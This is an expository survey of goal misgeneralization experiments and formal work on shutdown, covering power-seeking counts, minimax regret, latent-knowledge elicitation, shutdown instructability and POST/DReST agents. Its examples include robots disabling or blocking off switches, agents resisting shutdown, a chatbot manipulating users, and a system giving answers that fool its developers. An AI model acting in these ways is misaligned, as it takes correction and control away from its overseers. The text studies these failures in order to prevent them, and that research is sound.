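Unlike an agent that exploits a wrong reward, an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward it was trained on. It can even do worse than an agent that has stopped working, because it uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

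Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the *intended objective* and the reward that the agent appears to maximize in the new situation its *behavioural objective*. Their formal definition has to recognize goal-directed behaviour without assuming that the goal is the right one. It does this by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. On the first, an agent pursuing some reward function R produced the path. On the second, the path came from a *device* d, a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action and has no goal. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over many candidates:

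p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The weights η represent the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the paths τ it takes there.

Laurent Orseau, who had co-written the interruptibility theorems, checked the definition on hand-made paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, the agent explanation was about eight million times as likely as the device explanation. Other paths wandered at random unless they crossed a memorized route, and the method gave these only a 7% probability of coming from an agent. In large environments, the calculation quickly becomes impossible, and sensible weights are hard to choose.

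*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that also covers systems trained without a reward. Under this definition, a model is *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues do not require that the agent could have achieved the intended goal.

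Both definitions concern what a policy does, so they don't require the network to represent a goal internally or contain a learned optimizer. Neither specifies how bad the result has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues leave "low reward" undefined and that Shah and colleagues set no reference value. This matters in CoinRun, where an agent that ignores the coin often earns the reward anyway by running into it by accident.

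### How often the agents missed the coin

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *CoinRun*. They trained an agent in the same way as Langosco and colleagues, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was visible behind it.

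Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which a small share of the levels had a randomly placed coin. With a share of just 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. The 2% changed the average reward very little. If a policy that ignores the coin still hits it in 55.5% of the levels where it has moved, ignoring it costs an average of

0.02 × 0.445 × 10 = 0.089 points per level

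This is less than 1% of the maximum, yet it was enough to change what the agents pursued.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten training runs. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so the coin had hardly affected its behaviour. (Langosco and colleagues' agents did slightly better than an agent blind to the coin would have.) Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level, so the engineers only had to vary the coin's position enough to separate it from the wall.

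Armstrong and colleagues tried to repair the agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. Aligned AI's proprietary algorithm, which they developed, compares images from the old and new levels and constructs two candidate reward functions. A person then looks at two pictures to pick the right function. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. Without a human choice, an agent that maximized the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. The method needs access to the new kind of level before deployment, and the company tested it on this one game.

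### Cheese, keys and coloured spheres

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in mazes. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then tried placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable target.

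In a second maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. It was then tested on a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where the red line didn't block the way. The training reward was the same whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. If they wanted lines, the goal misgeneralized, but if they wanted yellow things, the agent did as intended.

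The keys-and-chests task separates a goal from a means to it. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys displayed in its inventory at the edge of the screen.

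Shah and colleagues found their most striking case in an agent that nobody had designed to fail. Another group had trained it to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world, in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could see its past reward. In training, it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

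The agent in this experiment had all the information it needed to notice the mistake. It had never been rewarded for following its partner as such, although its training included a separate exercise in predicting the partner's position. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck in one place.

A change in episode length can be enough to make an agent trained with a correct reward pursue the wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them and learned to favour shields. When these agents were run for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step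 episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

A system can even acquire the wrong goal without any update to its weights. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example contained two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered.

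Most of these examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the examples show that it can happen, but not how often.

### Nothing for the update rule to correct

In CoinRun's training levels, running to the right end while avoiding obstacles earns the full 10 points. An update rule can respond only to reward that the agent received or missed, and a coin-seeking agent would have received no more on these levels. Even if somebody proved that the training algorithm always converges to a policy with the highest expected return on the training levels, the agent that runs past the coin would satisfy the theorem.

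A guarantee about the policy, such as "the policy collects the coin wherever it lies", would have to cover the other levels too. That statement was false even though the reward was correct and the update rule worked as designed. In the two-weight example, training didn't change a weight that it never used. In CoinRun, training actively strengthened the habit of running right, because the habit kept earning the reward.

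A guarantee of correct value estimates would not have ensured that the agents learned the right goal. They were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that trains an *actor* to choose moves and a *critic* to estimate future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from CoinRun, with and without a coin. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall, but the actor walked through it in all 114 cases. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so correct estimates from the critic might still have left the actor with the wrong goal.

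Agents that never stop learning can correct such a goal, but perhaps too late. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continuously in a world where it earned points by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first the agent chopped too clumsily to exhaust the trees, so chopping better always earned it more points. Once it chopped well, it cleared the whole forest. After a long period of almost no reward, it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered. The interruptibility theorems don't cover such a world, because they assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

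None of these experiments involved an off switch. Leike and colleagues did train a deep network, Rainbow, with an update rule that ignores interruptions, but they tested its response to the switch in the same warehouse where it had learned. These results do not show how such a network would treat an unfamiliar off switch. To find out, researchers could train it in many warehouses where a floor button disables the switch, then replace the button with a lever. A robot that kept reaching its goal tile but left its route to pull the lever, rather than running into it by accident, would have acquired a goal that its training never rewarded.

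### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what an agent would do about shutdown if it learned a goal that fits its training data. They represent a goal as a reward for each state. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal under which the trained agent acts optimally in every state it visited in training. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes goals that reward the coin and goals that reward the end of the level.

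The agent then enters a state it has never seen. One of its actions there is to shut down, which leads with certainty to an off state, also new to the agent, that ends the episode. Its other actions lead to further unfamiliar states. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least a fraction

n / (n + 1)

of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n counts certain states that the agent can reach if it stays on. The agent must be able to return to such a state indefinitely, and the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, must be greater than 1.

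A discount factor of 0.9 makes this concrete. If the robot can enter a room on its first step and stay there, its visits add up to

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

so the room counts towards n. A room that it first enters on the thirtieth step gives a total of only 0.47 and does not count. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same distant room gives about 75 and does count. A more patient agent therefore has a larger n.

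The proof works by exchanging rewards. If shutting down is best under some goal, the off state must have a higher reward than any of the n states, because the robot could have collected any of those states' rewards more than once. Exchanging the off state's reward with that of one of the n states produces a goal under which the robot avoids shutdown, because it can collect the large reward repeatedly by staying on. The n possible exchanges never produce the same goal twice, so for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n rearrangements of the same rewards favour staying on.

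In the smallest interesting case, a truck takes the robot to a new building with two rooms, A and B. The robot can shut down at once, or enter either room and stay there. Its goal puts one point in one of three places:

- If the point is in the off state, shutting down earns 1 and staying on earns 0, so the robot shuts down.
- If the point is in room A, shutting down earns 0 and staying in A earns 10, so the robot stays on.
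- If the point is in room B, the same holds for B.

Here n is 2, and two of the three goals favour staying on, which is exactly n / (n + 1).

The true proportion can be much higher than this minimum. If each of the three places independently gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the robot shuts down only if the off state's reward is more than ten times the larger of the two rooms' rewards, which has a probability of 1 in 300.

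### From a count to a probability

To turn the count into a prediction, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the compatible set. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. Most of the argument depends on the goals being equally likely. If training in the two-room example produced the off-state goal nine times out of ten, the robot would usually shut down, even though two of the three goals still favour staying on.

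The count also depends on how finely we divide the world. If we divide room B into 50 tiles and the robot can stay on any of them, n rises from 2 to 51 and the guaranteed fraction rises from 67% to 98%, although the building and the robot haven't changed. A network that responds to "being in room B" doesn't have 50 independent preferences about its tiles, so giving each tile its own reward exaggerates the number of goals the network could have learned.

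Experiments give some idea of how training determines a policy's goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes. Twelve of the agents learned to seek one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 learned to seek one object and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects (276 pairs) and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

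The training reward did not directly constrain these choices, but they were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and the scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a cross-shaped goal produced the strongest preference. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the two goals shared no features. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could change the final preferences considerably.

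Such regularities are hard to explain if every compatible goal is equally likely to be drawn. They do not show whether real training favours shutdown more or less than the count suggests, because none of these mazes had an off switch. They also vary between set-ups. Langosco and colleagues' agent, for example, preferred the yellow gem, so it favoured colour over shape.

Another assumption is that no reward is negative. If the three rewards in the two-room example range from −1 to 1, the probability that shutting down is best rises from 0.3% to about 25%, because both rooms often have negative rewards and the robot can leave them only by shutting down. The robot would still usually stay on. In the original warehouse, the robot loses a point at every step, and one that had learned to dislike the passing of time might well prefer being off if that stopped the losses.

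The proof also needs every exchange of rewards between unseen states to produce another compatible goal. Krakovna and Kramar justify this only by noting that these exchanges do not change the rewards received in training. But Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward fits a policy's behaviour only if the policy could not gain by visiting states it avoided. If the training warehouse had an unlocked side room that the robot never entered, swapping a large reward into that room would make the goal incompatible. The argument holds if the robot could not have reached the unseen states during training, as when a truck later takes it to the new building. However, Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume only that the robot cannot get back from the new state to any training state.

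The off state must also be new. If the robot had been off during training, its behaviour would limit the reward that a compatible goal could assign to being off.

Without the random draw, we can conclude only that the agent could avoid shutdown. In a sufficiently new situation, many goals that fit the training behaviour perfectly would lead it to do so, and more data from the old situation cannot rule them out. Estimating how likely this is requires a theory of which goals networks tend to learn, and Brown and Young's experiments are an early step towards one.

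### Training against the worst level

Engineers can also change the objective so that rare situations count for more. Ordinary training aims for a high average return over a fixed mixture of levels. *Minimax regret* training instead aims to minimize the policy's largest regret across levels. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there. One can picture an adversary that keeps looking for the levels with the highest regret, so that the policy has to train on them.

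Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare the two objectives in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the right goal in that level. In other levels, pursuing the wrong goal is also optimal for the right one, so these levels provide no evidence against the wrong goal.

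A robot might train in 100 equally common warehouses, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. The goal tile is beside the loading door in 99 of them and elsewhere in one. If the robot always drives to the door, it gets a return of 1 in the 99 and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.99. Training that stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best average could stop at this one. But the policy's regret in the other warehouse is 1, so it fails a test that requires a regret of at most 0.02 in every warehouse.

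Their first theorem generalizes the robot's success on average. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and let ε be how far from optimal a policy may be when training stops. If α is no larger than ε, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment and does badly on the right one. The theorem shows that the objective permits this policy, but not that training will find it.

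The second theorem is the positive result. If a policy comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, then for every distribution Λ over the same levels,

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(π′; Λ) − ε

where V is the average return and the maximum is over all policies π′. The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero loses at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε in any mixture of levels. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return for every mixture must have a worst-case regret of at most ε.

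The adversary looks for high regret rather than low return because the mazes with the lowest return could be ones where nobody can reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing there.

This is a guarantee about the policy, with the set of levels as the stated class of situations. It holds however the policy was produced, but only if the policy really has the small regret. It requires several other things as well:

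- The maxima and minima in the definitions exist, as they do when there are finitely many levels, states and actions. The result also holds for infinite sets that meet this condition.
- The levels in deployment are among those the adversary can choose.
- The engineers can train in distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct there.
- The adversary finds the worst level. If it falls short by some amount, the bound weakens by the same amount.
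- The policy can see everything relevant about the level.

Without the last condition, the guarantee can become very weak. Suppose the tile is behind one of two identical doors, the robot can try only one, and success is worth 1. Its best strategy is to choose at random, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. Once it reaches that minimum, plain minimax training does nothing to bring its regret below 0.5 in an easy level where it can see the tile. The bound for the easy level then allows a loss of 0.5 + ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that refined versions of the objective can deal with this.

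The theorem guarantees a high return, but a robot with a high return may still disable its off switch. In Leike and colleagues' warehouse, the corridor has a return of −28 when interruptions count, and the route over the button has a return of 38. Leaving the switch working therefore has a regret of 66, so minimax training on that return would make the robot reliably disable the switch. If the engineers instead calculated regret from the uninterrupted returns of 44 and 38, the button route would have a regret of 6, and a tolerance of 2 points would rule it out. The same tolerance would still permit a route over the button that was only one step longer than the corridor.

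### How far the experiments matched the theorem

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' tasks. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In the second, it looks for cheese that is usually on a dish, and in the third, it looks for keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels only.

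Ordinary training on a fixed mixture sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal, as the first theorem allows. With cheese in the corner and with keys and chests, the agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. With cheese on a dish, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that was enough for the CoinRun agents is therefore not enough in every environment.

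The researchers approximated minimax regret in two ways. One method keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels to produce new ones. With cheese in the corner, all versions learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some needed fewer.

But most versions failed when the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture fell below some threshold, whereas under the theorem there would be no such threshold. An adversary that draws its levels from the training mixture can't repeat a distinguishing level it has never drawn. When the mixture contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

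Regret was also difficult to estimate, because it depends on how well a perfect policy would do. The practical estimate used the best return any agent had achieved in the level so far. In the world with keys and chests, agents rarely achieved a high return by chance in distinguishing levels, so the estimate missed much of the regret and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly with a program written for each task, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three worlds, even with the smallest share of distinguishing levels. Engineers will rarely have such a program for a task they need a neural network to solve.

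### Questions that developers cannot check

Minimax regret training relies on a correct reward in the situations where two goals diverge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where developers cannot provide such a reward. The developers want an AI system to report honestly on *latent* facts, which they cannot observe. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which facts affect which others, what the agent can see when it decides, and what determines its reward. If developers calculate the reward from their own observations, no arrow leads directly from a latent fact to the reward.

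One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from station reports. Neither the system nor its developers can observe the sunshine directly, so both infer it from measurements. An honest system gives its own best estimate, while another might give the answer the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers judge correctly, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. If an instrument later fails in a way that misleads the developers but not the system, the answers differ, and the honest system gets the lower score.

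Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The result holds even for agents that they call *robustly capable*, which follow the best policy for the training objective under every change in the environment. This is a stronger property than the near-optimal return that minimax regret guarantees. An adversary looking for regret could not expose the dishonest system, because that system earns the highest score wherever the developers' judgement determines the reward.

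The theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest system, but it does not estimate how often training would produce a dishonest one. It also does not rule out training strategies that use the network's internals as well as its answers.

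## Which properties could be required of the policy itself?

Engineers can also specify what the finished policy must do about shutdown and leave open how to produce it, whether with Q-learning, policy gradients or hand-written rules. Researchers have worked out two such conditions in detail. One requires that a person can always stop the agent and knows when to do so. The other requires that the agent never gives anything up to change how long it runs.

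### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) model shutdown as a short sequence of events. The agent acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent acts again. It then either shuts down or keeps running, and the outcome has a value U to the person, where zero is neutral. An agent counts as shut down only if any helpers it has created also stop. The model also covers requests that take effect directly, such as pulling the plug.

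A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the probability of shutdown, given a request, is 1. This has to hold even if we insert a request where the person would not have made one.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue is worse in expectation than shutting it down. The policy has to ensure this with probability 1.
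- *Caution*: if the agent always shut down at this point, the expected value for the person would be at least zero.

Safe interruptibility permits a warehouse robot to disable its off switch, or to drive past a broken off switch when people have no other way to stop it. The obedience condition rules out both behaviors, even on days when nobody wants to stop the robot.

Vigilance rules out a robot that obeys every request but hides a leaking battery from the camera, so the operator sees no reason to make a request. Caution rules out a robot that has connected the sprinklers to its own computer, so that switching the robot off floods the building and even a vigilant operator may have to let it run.

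Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy has an expected value of at least zero for the person. An example with invented numbers shows why. The operator's camera shows a clear floor 80% of the time and smoke the other 20%.

| Camera shows | Value of stopping the robot | Value of letting it work |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor | 1 | 10 |
| Smoke | −2 | −100 |

Always stopping the robot would be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so the policy is cautious. A vigilant operator stops the robot when there is smoke, and an obedient robot complies. If the operator lets it work on a clear floor, the average is

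0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6

A nervous operator who also stops it on a clear floor gets an average of 0.4. The average can't fall below this, because in each row the operator gets at least the value of stopping. Caution keeps the average of those stopping values at zero or above.

### Doing the right thing without being asked

Shutdown instructability requires somebody to watch the agent. Carey and Everitt compare it with a weaker condition, *shutdown alignment*, which requires the agent to shut down whenever that is better for the person in expectation, given what the person can observe, whether or not anyone asks it to. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned. A policy that is both cautious and shutdown aligned also has an expected value of at least zero.

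The converse fails, as Carey and Everitt show with the example of a chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it, although the conversation is good for some users and bad for others. One possible policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It can still infer the user's values from the distorted request, so it shuts down whenever it should. The policy is shutdown aligned, but the user has no control over it. If the user's values changed and the user simply wanted the chatbot to obey, the policy's expected value would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

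Turner had earlier proposed a test for this kind of control, called *non-obstruction*. A policy is non-obstructive if, when the person's values change and their requests change accordingly, it still does at least as well for the person as shutting down would. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy passes this test, for every change that leaves the person vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. A policy can pass without being cautious, because an agent that has made itself indispensable still does better than shutting down.

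The proof also shows why the policy is required to obey with a probability of exactly 1. If it disobeys in even one possible case, a change in values can be constructed that makes that case arbitrarily bad.

Under some conditions, a shutdown aligned policy must ensure vigilance and obey the shutdown requests that the person actually makes. Carey and Everitt call this *weak* shutdown instructability, because it doesn't cover requests that the person would never make. The agent must be cautious, must not shut down every time, and must be able to bring about its own shutdown. It must also be uncertain enough about the person's values that shutting down might be the better option whenever the person requests it or fails to be vigilant.

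### What an engineer would have to know

The definition of shutdown instructability concerns behaviour and its consequences, so testing a policy against it does not require access to the network's internals or a theory of its goals. But the result also depends on the person overseeing the policy, so the same weights could meet the definition with an attentive operator and fail with a distracted one. The probabilities also come from a model of the situation, so meeting the definition guarantees nothing about circumstances the model leaves out, such as the night shift.

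Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes any chosen reward subject to the three conditions, and it produces a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists. But the engineers would need the person's true utility function to run it exactly. If they had that, they could maximize it directly and would have much less need for instructions.

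Approximations may be possible. To help the person stay vigilant, Carey and Everitt suggest having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, or training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Penalties for large or irreversible side effects might make an agent more cautious. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, since vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement.

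Whether a policy obeys a shutdown command doesn't depend on anyone's values, but engineers still have to define shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and would achieve little if the system had delegated its work to other agents.

The condition also does not prevent all manipulation. A shutdown instructable agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the combined result was good enough for a vigilant person to let it continue. The condition is therefore weaker than corrigibility as MIRI's researchers described it, which forbids attempts to manipulate the programmers.

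### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for a condition that doesn't depend on human values. Even "never resist shutdown" depends on them, because an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not. Thornley expects simpler conditions to be easier to train. He proposes one as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give agents the right goals and also fail to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

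Thornley's condition is about *trajectories*, which are possible lives of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

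A POST-agent differs from an agent that scores every trajectory with a single number. If a robot of the second kind values a short and a long shift at 50 points each, adding one point to the long shift gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. A POST-agent still chooses between the shifts at random, whether the long one is worth 51 points or 1,000. People's choices can be somewhat similar. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

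A robot that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would not be safe. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world should give some probability to every length of time before shutdown, whatever it does, so its actions only make some lengths more likely than others. He also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone who doesn't mind which flavour they get won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel.

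From these assumptions, Thornley derives *Neutrality*. If two actions leave the same lengths possible, and one of them is at least as good at every length and better at some length, the agent always chooses that one, regardless of how the actions change the probabilities. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Action | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Average |
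|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes the longer run much more likely. An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips therefore resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because that gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long. Its goal is still useless to everyone else, but it doesn't resist shutdown to pursue it.

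The argument applies whenever resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at some length, with no compensating benefit at another. Thornley thinks this is almost always the case, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. An exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. The robot that fetches a box from the tile with the button is a similar case. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

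### Lengths that almost never occur

Neutrality alone does not settle many choices. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the second step, if it is still running then. Taking the money now is better if the agent runs for one step, and investing is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore adds further assumptions to derive *Neutrality+*, which requires the agent to add up each action's expected utilities across the possible run lengths and choose the action with the highest total. With one unit of utility per dollar, taking the money now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

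The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in these sums. R. J. Hudson, who has proposed a different design for agents that accept shutdown, has objected that very unlikely events can steer agents that use these sums. In the investment example, if the chance of reaching the second step were one in a million, investing would earn the user an average of $0.000003 instead of $1, but the totals would still be 3 and 2, and the agent would still invest. Someone could therefore control the agent by attaching a large enough prize to an extremely unlikely length.

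Thornley's framework allows a partial answer, because designers can choose how to scale utility in runs of different lengths. If they count a dollar in the two-step run as a millionth of a dollar in the one-step run, the totals become 0.000003 for investing and 1.000001 for taking the money, so the agent takes the money. But training would set these scales in advance, while the chance of an early shutdown varies from task to task.

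Neutrality+ can also recommend resistance. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent treats successful resistance as evidence that it is powerful, so it expects 10 paperclips from a two-step run after resisting. If every paperclip counts equally, resisting now totals 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown totals 1 + 3 = 4.

Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would then expect 11 paperclips from a token attempt, so it would prefer that to a serious one. In his example, the token attempt raises the agent's chance of a second step only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

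### Measuring randomness

To test whether a policy has no preference about length, researchers measure how random its choice is. The *neutrality* score, with a small n, is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities p of the different lengths:

neutrality = −Σ p · log₂ p

If the agent chooses each of two lengths half the time, each contributes 0.5 × 1, and the score is 1 bit, the maximum for two lengths. If it chooses one length 90% of the time, the score is

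0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47

An agent that always chooses the same length scores 0. The companion score, *usefulness*, compares what the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, averaged over its choices. An agent that chooses a short run and collects as much as possible in it gets the maximum usefulness score, even if it could have collected far more in a longer run.

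### A reward for varying the length

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy without any randomness is always among the best, so ordinary rewards give an agent no reason to choose at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained agents with a reward designed to change this, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays the same small world many times in a row without being able to remember its earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns it

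λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the current length. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at this length, removes the advantage of longer runs.

With λ = 0.9 and two possible run lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets 0.59 times the normal reward for choosing it again, but 1.69 times for switching. An agent that remembers its earlier choices could alternate, but an agent without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability. In a series of two runs, an agent that collects every available coin earns 2.001 on average if it chooses each length half the time, 1.968 if it chooses one length 90% of the time, and 1.949 if it always makes the same choice.

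Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected DReST return is maximally neutral and useful. This guarantee is about the training objective and covers only the worlds in which the agent trains. In their experiment, simple agents with a table of action preferences learned to be neutral and useful, but they trained on a single gridworld.

### Gridworlds the networks had never seen

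In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated, reflected or shifted versions of the same layouts, and tested the networks on another 200 whose layouts never appeared in training. Each gridworld is at most five tiles by five and contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. The researchers used two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps, and repeated each experiment five times. For comparison, they trained other networks with an ordinary reward equal to the value of each coin.

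| Training | Usefulness in training worlds | Usefulness in new worlds | Neutrality in training worlds | Neutrality in new worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.747 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.769 |

The DReST networks were more useful in new worlds than the other networks. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices reduced overfitting, the learning of details specific to the training worlds.

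Much of the neutrality carried over to new worlds, but the averages don't show how it varied between them. An average neutrality of 0.747 could mean that the network splits its choices about 79 to 21 in every world, or that it splits them evenly in three-quarters of the worlds and has a fixed preference in the rest, where Thornley's argument would not apply.

Training on more varied worlds made the PPO networks much more neutral in new worlds. After 20 million steps on just 34 layouts, without rotations or other variants, their neutrality was 0.846 in training but only 0.524 in new worlds. With all 976 gridworlds, it was 0.805 in new worlds.

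The team also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on multiple-choice descriptions of such worlds. On 1,000 new prompts with higher coin values, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, so it never chose an option that wasted the time available. A model trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button every time. The new prompts differed very little from the training prompts.

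### What random choice costs

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that POST imposes an unnecessarily high "safety tax" on agents. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, an agent that chooses evenly between them collects 51 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The number of coins lost grows without limit as the value of the long run rises. With two lengths, the agent never loses more than half of what an ordinary agent would collect, but with ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest run, it would lose about nine-tenths.

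He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they would be better off with the money whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, so they shouldn't pay their taxes. This person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can at each length but ignores that it could choose a better length.

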